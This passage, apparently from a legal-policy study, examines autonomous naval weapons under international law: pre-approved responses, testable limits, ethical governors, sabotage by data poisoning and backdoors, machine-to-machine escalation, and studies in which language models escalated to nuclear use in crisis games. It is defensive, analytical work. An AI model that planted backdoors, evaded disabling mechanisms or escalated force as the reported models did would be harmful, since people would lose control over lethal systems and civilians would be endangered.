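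Roscini replies that this mistakes a probability for a certainty. Even a certain attack would not justify force if it were far off, because the threatened state would have more time to prevent it peacefully. A model's correct forecast of a 90% chance of attack within ten years also implies only about a one in 1,600 chance on any given day, if the risk is the same every day. State A could guard against this danger by using forecasts to alert its officers or reposition its vehicles, but never to support a decision to fire.

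### Making the judgment in advance

Roscini's objection is much weaker if the machine never has to apply these concepts. State A's lawyers and commanders could decide beforehand that a particular response is lawful in a narrow class of situations, and its engineers could build limits that prevent any other response. Deeks and colleagues similarly suggest that programmers of automated cyber defences could restrict what an algorithm may do or have it raise an alarm under certain conditions.

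Suppose the lawyers consider a missile that has left a ship in the strait, is heading for the coast and will arrive within two minutes. A demand to stop would come too late, and shooting the missile down over the sea is unlikely to hurt anyone. The lawyers can judge that response reasonable and approve it themselves, so the vehicle only has to calculate where the missile is and where it is going.

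The approval depends on the political situation, so it should expire. If it lasts 24 hours and officers renew it only after checking for a ceasefire or a Security Council decision, a vehicle that loses contact will lose its permission to fire within a day.

Suppose that, in a case nobody foresaw, a fault on State B's frigate launches a missile towards the coast. The captain immediately radios that it was an accident, but every condition on the lawyers' list is met. The vehicle responds correctly if the lawyers approved only shooting down the missile. If they also approved sinking the frigate, it kills a crew that had no intention of attacking, because nobody programmed it to take account of radio messages. An officer who heard the captain might well have held fire.

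State A could add a rule about such messages, but an attacker could then send a false apology to gain time, and the list would still omit other cases. It is safer to approve in advance only responses that would be acceptable even if the lawyers' assumptions were wrong. Shooting down a missile usually meets that condition, but sinking a crewed ship rarely does, so State A would have to limit advance approval for sinking ships to a much narrower class of cases, such as when a ship keeps launching missiles at people after a demand to stop.

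### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an early prototype that restricts a robot's lethal actions to those consistent with the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who worked on the design, argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers.

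The governor stores a set of constraints in a logical form that a computer can evaluate. Some can use deontic logic, which represents what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. When the governor has to intervene, it warns the operator of a possible violation and notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another plan. State A could write a constraint that forbids firing at a ship that has stopped attacking and turned away.

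The governor was part of a larger programme. In an earlier report, whose abstract is reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, Arkin also recommended building ethical constraints into a robot's behaviour from the start. In a paper for the UNODA collection, he wrote that a robot, like a soldier, must have a mission and may use lethal force only in support of it.

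Critics doubted that robots could make the judgments the laws of war require. Lucas (2021) cites both Arkin's 2010 defence of the idea and an opposing article by another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting". A serious weakness of a governor is that it cannot correct a false description of the scene. If State A's classifier wrongly identifies a passing frigate as having launched a missile, a rule against firing at ships that have not launched will not stop the attack.

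The prototype also enforced rules for a robot that was already fighting. A version for peacetime would need constraints on when fighting may begin.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever used the design. Arkin told the technology journalist Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback. Leys reports that the US government later took a view similar to Arkin's in a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's runtime assurance, in which a monitor can switch from a trained model to a simpler system, resembles the governor, but this does not show that one led to the other.

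### Limits that engineers can build and test

State A can keep its vehicles within the situations the lawyers approved by combining several limits. A list of permitted targets prevents the vehicles from striking things whose destruction would not help to stop the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States had to show that the platforms were military targets, and the ICJ found its evidence insufficient. State A could permit only missiles in flight and the ship that launched them, which would have spared 19 of the 20 warships in the earlier example. Testers should place similar ships near the launching ship and check that the vehicle never selects the wrong one. The tests should also include a warship that has just rescued ferry passengers, because a ship's type does not show who is aboard.

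Area and time limits keep the response close to the attack. A vehicle confined to State A's waters cannot chase a ship into State B's harbour. If permission to fire at a ship ends ten minutes after that ship's last launch, the vehicle cannot carry out a reprisal the next day. Testers can check these limits by placing targets just beyond each one, feeding the vehicle a false position and setting its clock wrong. The vehicle should hold fire when its position sources disagree.

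Warning before firing prevents attacks on captains who are lost or would have turned back if asked. It also helps State A meet the expectation that it demand an end to an attack. Michael Schmitt wrote in Just Security that a state should, where feasible, warn an intruding military aircraft before using force against it. A warning is useful only if the other side can receive it. Deeks and Anderson (2019), in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, report that Japan approved a plan in 2013 to shoot down foreign drones that ignored warnings, after concluding that Chinese drones had cameras that could detect the warnings.

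Testers should check whether role-playing captains hear a warning, understand it and have time to obey. Suppose a ship is approaching the vehicle at 20 knots. If the vehicle warns the ship at six kilometres and must take further action at three, the captain has about five minutes to turn.

Graded responses stop the vehicle from going straight to lethal force. Each step can have its own threshold. By the earlier formula *F* / (*F* + *M*), if a needless radio warning does a hundredth of the harm of failing to warn, the vehicle should send one when the probability of an attack is only about 1%. Sinking a ship would still require a probability of 90% and compliance with every other limit. The vehicle must also be able to return to a lower step, because force that was proportionate a minute ago may no longer be. Testers can have a ship turn away at each step and check that the vehicle stops.

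Caps on munitions limit the total damage. Suppose each missile independently has a 60% chance of disabling a ship. Two missiles have an 84% chance and three have about 94%. A fourth adds less than four percentage points, so State A might choose a cap of three. If the vehicle checks the result after each missile and stops once the ship is disabled, it will fire about 1.6 missiles on average instead of three.

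A cap on each vehicle is not enough, because 20 vehicles limited to three missiles each could still fire 60 at one ship. Vehicles that cannot communicate underwater could each have a separate sector and fire only at ships inside it. Testers should simulate one launch that the whole fleet detects and count the missiles the fleet fires in return.

A high threshold for hostile intent keeps the vehicles from treating a threat as an attack. Deeks and colleagues note that a state may act aggressively without planning to use force, either to provoke a reaction or to show that it is prepared to fight. Their example is Iraqi troop movements towards Kuwait's border in the 1990s. Under the most cautious threshold, a vehicle would never fire on inferred intent alone. Testers should ask role-playing captains to bluff by pointing guns, opening missile hatches and racing towards the vehicle before turning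 away.

Holding fire when unsure prevents a vehicle from acting on incomplete or conflicting evidence. Leys describes how the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and its crew believed they were under attack. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, disagreed and refused to give the consent that Soviet rules required for a launch.

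Roscini wonders whether an AI system would have been as cautious. A machine would not suffer from the heat and exhaustion that affected B-59's crew, but it might lack the wider understanding that led Arkhipov to doubt the attack. State A can still copy the rule that made Arkhipov's refusal decisive by letting any one of several different checks block a launch. Testers can disable a sensor or give two sensors conflicting data, and see whether the vehicle holds fire.

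Finally, a person must be able to interrupt the response. Roscini would require this so that someone can stop it after an error, when a peaceful alternative appears, or when the Security Council acts. Testers should order a stop at random moments, including while a missile is in flight, and measure how long it takes for every vehicle to stop. If vehicles make contact only every six hours, one could continue fighting for almost six hours after a ceasefire. State A would have to shorten that interval or make permission to fire expire sooner.

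These limits also weaken the defence. An enemy that learns where the boundary lies can launch from just outside it, and one that knows about the checks can try to confuse a single sensor. State A would need other defences for attacks that the fleet is not allowed to respond to.

### A patrol vessel meets a foreign warship

Suppose State A also operates an uncrewed surface patrol vessel carrying decoys, interceptors and three anti-ship missiles. A State B warship meets it in State A's territorial sea in peacetime. In the table, a radar lock means that the warship points a targeting radar steadily at the vessel, as it might just before firing.

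| What the warship does | What the vessel may do by itself | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches at speed | Move away, send a radio warning and alert an officer ashore | The approach may be harmless, and moving away is a reasonable alternative to force |
| Locks its radar on the vessel | Warn again, move further away and prepare its decoys | A lock may come before an attack, but it may also be a threat or an exercise |
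| Fires a warning shot | Withdraw, demand that the firing stop and record the event | The shot was not meant to hit, and withdrawing may end the encounter |
| Launches a missile at the vessel | Use decoys and shoot down the missile | This protects the vessel without killing anyone |
| Launches missiles at a town or a crewed ship | Shoot down the missiles and demand that the warship stop; fire at it only if it launches again and an officer cannot respond in time | An attack on people is under way, and interceptors may not stop every missile |

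The last row is the only one in which the vessel may fire at the warship. If the warship has eight missiles and each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the interceptors, the chance that at least one gets through is about 57%. If the missiles leave 20 seconds apart, the last leaves 140 seconds after the first. An officer may not have time to assess the situation, so waiting for the officer's decision could lead to deaths. Requiring a second launch reduces the risk of sinking a ship over one accidental launch, although a serious fault could launch two missiles.

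The vessel also has to establish where the missile is heading. A ship might launch a missile in an exercise or at a target in another country, and neither would be an attack on State A. My earlier requirement that a vehicle never fire at a ship that has not launched a weapon is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

State B's warships in Deeks's scenario did nothing as threatening as the acts listed in the table, so a vessel that followed these rules would have let them pass. It could still sink them if its sensors falsely reported repeated launches. Leys quotes Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as warning that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence may fire when people wish it had not.

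### May an uncrewed vehicle kill to protect itself?

The table forbids the patrol vessel to fire at a warship that attacks only the vessel. A crewed ship in the same position could have a strong claim to fire back, because its sailors might die. The law is much less clear when the attack can destroy only a machine.

The question arose in practice on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Persian Gulf. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Deeks and Anderson wrote the same day that if the American account was correct, Iran had acted unlawfully, but most observers would think the United States could respond only without military force. The attack could not have killed anyone, which weighed against a claim of self-defence. Deeks and Anderson knew of no earlier case that raised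 the issue.

The right to use force in self-defence depends partly on what counts as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved that term for the most serious uses of force. Opinio Juris' *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019) reports that Schmitt thought the shooting down of the drone could be a "frontier incident", a lesser clash that gives no right to use force in self-defence, even if the drone was over international waters. The United States rejects the ICJ's distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right. In January 2020 it told the Security Council that the shooting down was one of a series of armed attacks.

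Iran also invoked self-defence. Just Security's *Iran’s Shifting Views on Self-Defense and ‘Intraterritorial’ Force* quotes a letter in which Iran told the UN that the drone had ignored repeated radio warnings and that Iranian air defences had acted under Article 51. Deeks and Anderson had found no sign in early reports that Iran had warned the drone or regarded its flight as an armed attack. Both governments were therefore willing to use the language of self-defence for an incident with an uncrewed aircraft, but this does not show that other states agree.

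Their arguments concerned what a state may do after an attack. A vehicle defending itself raises the same issues, with less time to resolve them. Under the ICJ's view, destroying one uncrewed vehicle may not be an armed attack, and if it isn't, Article 51 gives no right to kill the attackers. Even under the American view, force must be necessary and proportionate, and a vehicle that can retreat, release decoys or shoot down an incoming missile has alternatives to killing the crew that fired it.

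States also seem to value crewed aircraft more than uncrewed ones. In an American war game reported by Air Force Times, every team approved strikes after an enemy killed a pilot, but none did after the loss of a drone. This was only a game, but the result matches the restraint that Deeks and Anderson describe after earlier attacks on American drones.

A drawback of completely banning lethal self-protection is that other states may attack uncrewed vehicles if they expect no forceful response. Repeated attacks could also strengthen a state's claim of self-defence because, as Roscini notes, the state may judge its response against the whole series of attacks. But officials ashore can make that assessment over days or weeks, so the vehicle does not have to make it in seconds.

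An exception may be justified when losing the vehicle would immediately put people in danger. If the patrol vessel is a town's only defence against incoming missiles, an attack on it may be part of an attack on the town. State A could define that situation in advance and allow the exception only while missiles are approaching. Otherwise, it has good reason to accept the loss of a vehicle. When China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, the United States protested and China returned it within days. A drone programmed to resist with lethal force could have killed Chinese sailors to protect equipment that diplomats recovered.

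## Must a state also prepare for sabotage and for encounters with other machines?

In the second of Deeks's three scenarios, an adversary has corrupted the system. Limits built into a vehicle's software protect people only if nobody has altered the software or the data behind it. In the third scenario, the foreign vessels are also autonomous, and a warning protects them only if they can recognise it.

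### A cruise ship and a naval centre

State B secretly corrupts the data on which State A trains its underwater vehicles, so that they will detect threats that do not exist. State B knows that the vehicles may then fire at harmless objects, though it does not necessarily want this. The vehicles later mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, flying the flag of neighbouring State C, for a State C warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory.

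Deeks describes two versions of the sabotage. In one, State B corrupts the data before State A reviews and tests the fleet. In the other, State A tests an intact system, and State B later breaks into it, works out how the model functions and changes it. State A's original tests could reveal the first kind of sabotage but not the second.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Ordinary data errors usually lower a model's accuracy, which testers can measure. A saboteur wants the model to pass its tests, so they may try to create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

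There is good reason not to rely on a very large dataset to dilute a few corrupted items. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The experiment did not cover sonar classifiers, and the backdoor it tested only made the models produce gibberish.

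Random checks are also likely to miss so few corrupt recordings. If 250 of State A's 10 million recordings are corrupt, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Tracing a sample back to its source, as in the earlier contract example, is a reasonable way to find careless record-keeping, but to find sabotage State A needs to check every recording automatically.

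Error-free tests are also weaker evidence if someone may have tampered with the system. If a trigger occurs by chance in one encounter in a million, 300,000 tests have about a 26% chance of including it. The one-in-a-million rate itself understates the danger, because State B can produce the trigger whenever it likes. The upper bounds on error rates that State A calculated from its tests therefore hold only if nobody has tampered with the system.

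### Defences against sabotage

No single defence covers both versions of the scenario, so State A would need several:

| Defence | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data origin | Recordings that nobody can trace to an approved sensor | False data from a trusted supplier |
| Access control | Changes by outsiders or by one insider | Insiders who work together |
| Independent reference tests | Sabotage that changes the results on known cases | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
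| Integrity checks | Changes to the software after approval | Sabotage before approval |
| Disabling mechanism | Further attacks by a system that State A knows is compromised | The first attack, if nothing reveals the sabotage beforehand |

Records of origin are more useful if the sensor that makes a recording also computes a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recording. State A can store the fingerprints on a separate network and check the whole dataset against them before each round of training.

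State A could control access by requiring two people to approve every change to the data, the model or the firing rules, and by keeping a log of who did what. The same rules should apply to suppliers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data for later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate.

A separate team should collect the reference tests with its own sensors and keep them away from the developers, so that State B would have to corrupt two collections instead of one. Cruise ships are common enough that any good reference set would include many of them, so State A would have little excuse for missing it if the vehicles misclassified cruise ships in general. A backdoor that affected only one ship under unusual conditions would be much harder to find. Comparing the model with one trained on different data could also help.

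Integrity checks apply the fingerprint method to the finished software. While a vehicle is at sea, a protected chip on board can repeat the pre-patrol comparison with the approved version. But the check cannot detect false signals from outside. An adversary or third party could feed an intact system misleading information to make it fire first, a danger Leys calls spoofing. Requiring different kinds of sensor to agree offers some protection, as do the limits on what the vehicle may attack.

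Deeks treats the lack of a mechanism to neutralise a hacked system as relevant to whether State A acted reasonably. Such a mechanism could disarm a vehicle when its integrity check fails or when officers ashore send an authenticated command. It has to run on separate hardware, or a saboteur who controls the main software could switch it off. An enemy who could trigger the mechanism could also use it to disarm the fleet guarding the coast before an attack. In peacetime State A should usually accept that risk, since it can send crewed ships to replace a disarmed fleet but cannot undo an attack on a neighbour.

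Deeks thinks State A would probably be responsible if the poisoning happened before its weapons review, assuming that a reasonable state would have prevented it or found it in testing. If State B hacked a well-protected system after the tests, State A could argue that it had met the standard of care, or plead force majeure, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control.

State B might also be responsible. Few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force. But the argument that State B caused an unlawful use of force against State C is stronger if it could foresee that the vehicles might launch missiles. Otherwise, Deeks thinks State B broke the rule against intervening in State A's affairs. Humanitarian law doesn't necessarily forbid sabotaging an adversary's weapons, but State B took no evident steps to keep the sabotaged fleet from killing civilians.

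### How two cautious designs produce an attack

In Deeks's third scenario, which involves no tampering, States A and B have each built underwater vehicles and tested them in conditions they believed were realistic. Neither state expected its vehicles to meet another state's uncrewed vehicles, but the two states' vehicles meet just outside State A's territorial sea. The table adds a plausible reason for each design choice.

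| Step | What happens | Why designers might allow it | Rule that it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State A's vehicles move slowly closer and use active sonar to study State B's vehicles and their weapons | A coastal patrol needs to know what is nearby | State B's vehicles jam any adversary's active sonar |
| 2 | State B's vehicles jam the sonar | Jamming protects them without damaging anything | State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source |
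| 3 | State A's vehicles fire warning shots | A warning gives the other side a chance to leave | State B's vehicles fire at anything that shoots in their direction |
| 4 | State B's vehicles sink all of State A's vehicles with missiles | A vehicle that cannot fire back is easy to destroy | None, because State A's vehicles are gone |

Every component worked as its designers intended. A lawyer who reviewed either design alone might have approved it. The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations says that warning shots are not a use of force, and many rules of engagement let sailors respond to hostile fire.

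Deeks nevertheless finds weaknesses in both designs. Jamming is not particularly threatening, so State A may have been unreasonable to make it a trigger for gunfire, or to omit milder warnings. Deeks is less sure about State B. Its vehicles were in international waters, where shots might reasonably appear hostile, but no human life was at risk. Warning shots are meant for a captain who understands them. Deeks suggests that once several states have vehicles that may not understand a warning shot, it may no longer be reasonable for a vehicle to fire one.

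Changing any one of the rules would have prevented the sinkings. State A's vehicles could have backed away from the jamming and reported it. State B's vehicles could have followed a rule that Leys proposes for some circumstances, under which an autonomous weapon may shoot back only after it has been hit. They would then have held fire, because the warning shots hit nothing.

### Why separate tests miss the danger

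Leys compares encounters between machines to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms pushed the Dow Jones share index down about 10% within minutes. In another of Leys's examples, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million.

In a simple model of how this can happen, one program always charges 1% less than its competitor, and the other always charges 25% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375, so a $50 book passes $23.7 million after 62 rounds. Against a shop with a fixed price, either program would immediately settle on a sensible price. The fault lies in how the two programs interact, so testing either one against a competitor that does not react cannot reveal it.

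Force can grow in the same way. If State A's vehicles respond with *a* times the force they detect, and State B's with *b* times, the exchange grows whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1. If State A chooses a cautious *a* of 0.5, the exchange dies out if *b* is 1.5, because the product is 0.75, but grows if *b* is 3, because the product is 1.5. State A cannot find a safe multiplier without knowing *b*, but it can set a fixed ceiling, such as never firing at or near an uncrewed vehicle that has harmed nobody. The ceiling won't stop State B's vehicles from firing, but it keeps State A's vehicles from driving the escalation.

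The exchange can also end before anyone ashore understands it. If each of the four steps takes five seconds, the whole encounter lasts 20 seconds. A compulsory pause of several minutes after the first sign of jamming would give an officer time to recall the vehicles.

RAND, an American research organisation, found a similar problem in a war game with human players. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. One exploratory game is weak evidence of how often such escalation would happen, but RAND's recommendation to evaluate new systems for their potential to escalate applies directly to State A.

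### Trials against an opponent system

State A is unlikely to obtain State B's software, since rivals have no reason to share their algorithms. It can ask a separate team of its own, or an ally, to build an opponent without seeing State A's rules. The trials could go as follows:

1. Testers place both sets of vehicles in a simulated sea and vary the opponent's behaviour. In some runs it retreats, in others it jams, follows or shoots.
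2. They record the strongest action each side takes and how quickly the exchange reaches it.
3. If an encounter ends in weapons fire, they look for the earliest point at which a different rule for State A's vehicles would have prevented it.
4. Engineers change that rule, and testers repeat every encounter, because the change may cause trouble elsewhere.
5. The two sets of vehicles meet at sea with their launchers empty, which may reveal delays and sonar interference that the simulator left out.

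Testers can try every version of a simple opponent. If an opponent has six decision points with four possible reactions at each, it has 4^6 = 4,096 versions. A simulator that completes ten encounters a second can run 100 against every version in about 11 hours. In Deeks's scenario, these tests would probably have exposed the danger, because jamming sonar and returning fire are both obvious reactions to include.

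A foreign system with a trained model is more complicated than a list of reactions, and State B may update it after the trials. State A's engineers may also build the same assumptions into the test opponent that they built into the fleet. An ally's vehicles offer a more independent test, though allies often share doctrine and suppliers. State A therefore learns more from a failure in these trials than from a success, because a success covers only the kinds of opponents that people thought to build.

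### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the recent experiments on AI escalation concern language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

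At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. Deadlines also changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six of eight.

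Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that player knew of the change. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger but simpler design. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions.

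These results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the 2% from Jensen and colleagues is a share of single answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it.

The design of the games may explain much of the remaining difference. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a game that League and Dawson ran between two nuclear-armed states. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson could not establish the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and allowed free-form moves instead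 of using Payne's menu.

It is also unclear whether people would behave better. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of university students in four simulated crises. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% in the second. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 214 national security experts and found considerable overall agreement but significant differences in individual actions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

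None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for State A's fleet, because a sonar classifier does not reason about its reputation or plan a bluff. The results are more relevant if State A uses a general-purpose model to combine intelligence or advise officers. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use these models for decision support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

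State A can also model its own trials on the experiments, whatever software it uses. Testers should vary the goals and deadlines they give an opponent, repeat each encounter, and include accidents that only one side knows about. Like Payne's players, a foreign vehicle would detect an accidental shot but not recognize it as an accident.

### Deeks's additional checks

Deeks would add three checks before deployment: very high confidence in the system's performance, authorised attempts to hack it, and trials against an adversarial system.

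The earlier calculations show how State A could quantify the first of these. But a bound from clean tests against ordinary ships does not cover sabotage or foreign machines, so the other two checks require different kinds of tests.

A team independent of the developers should carry out the authorised hacking and examine the training data, the software, the communications and the disabling mechanism. If it finds nothing, the system might be secure or the team might have been weak. State A could learn more by employing two teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, making 14 different faults. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are 10 ÷ 2/3 = 15 in total, and one remains undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to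 miss the faults that are hardest to find.

Few militaries had an established method for this work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the SABER programme to build a model team for attacking AI-enabled ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. It described the operational security risks of such systems as "largely unknown". According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed capability for assessing the AI-enabled systems already deployed. A tribunal could expect State A to have attempted this work, but could not fairly expect it to have followed a mature standard practice.

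### Objective reasonableness or an abundance of caution?

In Deeks's account, states could require these checks by treating them as part of objective reasonableness or by adopting a higher "abundance of caution" standard that lists them expressly.

The argument for the first is that reasonable care depends on the danger and on what a state can foresee. Deeks suggests that an encounter like the one in the third scenario might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when it would have been very rare. So many states now use underwater vehicles that Deeks calls such an encounter "eminently foreseeable" and concludes that both states were unreasonable not to foresee it. On this view, the law has not changed, but a state must now do more to comply.

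Its weakness is that a tribunal usually judges reasonableness partly by what other states do. If hardly any of them run these trials, State A could say it was as careful as everyone else.

A higher standard would address that defence by specifying in advance what states must do. Deeks compares such a standard to the precautionary approach in other areas of international law, where states sometimes regulate a hazard before scientists are certain of the risk. But the standard would not bind states until they agreed to it. Proposing a separate standard could also weaken the existing one, because a state that skipped the checks could argue that ordinary reasonableness must require less.

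Objective reasonableness comfortably supports requiring hacking attempts and trials against other machines for any armed fleet that may meet foreign vehicles. These tests address known dangers, and a state can carry them out at least in a basic form. A requirement of very high confidence is harder to derive from reasonableness alone, since no accepted figure exists and tests may be unable to establish one for a real crisis. States would do better to agree on that requirement expressly.

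Deeks believes that the additional checks would very likely have prevented the mistakes in all three scenarios. The claim is most convincing for the encounter between the two fleets, where a fairly simple opponent would have exposed the problem. It is less certain for the poisoned fleet, because a good hacking team can still miss a hidden trigger.

### Cost, delay and less careful rivals

The checks are worth paying for when they cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent. Suppose they cost $50 million, and the accident they guard against would destroy two warships worth $1 billion each. They would break even if they reduced the chance of that accident by 2.5 percentage points, even without counting the crews' lives or the risk of war. A small navy may still be unable to afford them. It could share an opponent system with allies or have an officer approve every launch.

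Delay is more serious if a state expects an attack soon. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that officials scheduled SABER to last about two years, with three-quarters of that time set aside to build the team and its tools and carry out assessments. Later programmes could reuse those tools. State A could also begin the hacking attempts during development, and use the fleet for unarmed surveillance until it passes the tests. If an attack seemed imminent, State A might reasonably shorten some checks, but it would then have a strong reason to permit only defensive actions, such as shooting down missiles.

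Governments may worry most about giving an advantage to rivals that skip the checks. Erskine and Miller describe a widely shared sense of urgency in the global competition over AI. Payne's games partly support this worry, since opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline. Similarly, if a rival learned that State A's vehicles always back away, it could use its own vehicles to push them out of an area.

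But a fleet can be carefully tested and still defend itself. State A can test a vehicle that shoots down missiles as thoroughly as one that withdraws, and it can send a crewed ship to confront a rival that keeps challenging it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on strategic stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, a nuclear-armed state with secure retaliatory forces loses little by fielding a coastal fleet a year after its rival.

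A careless rival also makes the checks more valuable to State A. An opponent that has not tested its vehicles against other machines is more likely to have given them a rule like State B's, and State A's fleet will meet those vehicles whether or not State A has finished testing. Skipping the trials would get the fleet to sea sooner, but State A would not learn how the two systems interact until both were armed.

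## What do states now require before such a system is fielded?

To decide what a reasonable state does before arming a fleet like State A's, a tribunal could start with the rules governments have written for their own forces. These rules show what governments consider feasible and worthwhile. They are weaker evidence of what international law requires, because a government may adopt a rule out of prudence and later drop it without thinking it has broken any obligation.

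### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The most detailed public rules are American. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The 2023 version requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification, which checks that engineers built it to its specification; validation, which checks that the specification suits the real task; and realistic developmental and operational testing.

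Together with training and doctrine, this work has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy that adapts to it. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. The 2012 version told officials to "ensure" such results, and Scharre (2023) calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on them.

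The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The sinking of State B's ships would almost certainly qualify. The directive also defines "failure" broadly, with coding errors, decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes. If the United States had fielded State A's fleet, it could hardly deny a failure on the grounds that the vehicles followed their program in unusual circumstances.

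The directive, however, defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. That is sensible for an interceptor under missile attack. But "acceptable" would need a much stricter reading for a coastal fleet in peacetime, because nearly every ship is harmless and holding fire is nearly always right.

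Several of the testing rules closely match the precautions State A needs. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and repeatedly attack the system's software. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system using new data. After any later change, they must check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. These duties apply whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, and prototypes count as fielded if they enter operational use.

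US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Some people inside the Pentagon have misread this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, as saying in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS said this was wrong. The misunderstanding could make systems less safe, because an official who believes a person will check every target may accept weaker tests.

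### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

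In the first round, officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that testers have a plan, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They also need a final legal review and a plan for monitoring changes in the system's surroundings, data inputs and use. Testing standards must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a fleet that could start a war should face a more demanding review than one that could only waste interceptors.

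An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Sending State A's fleet to a very different strait could require a new review even if its software hasn't changed.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
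- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against materiel targets, such as missiles, in attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle.
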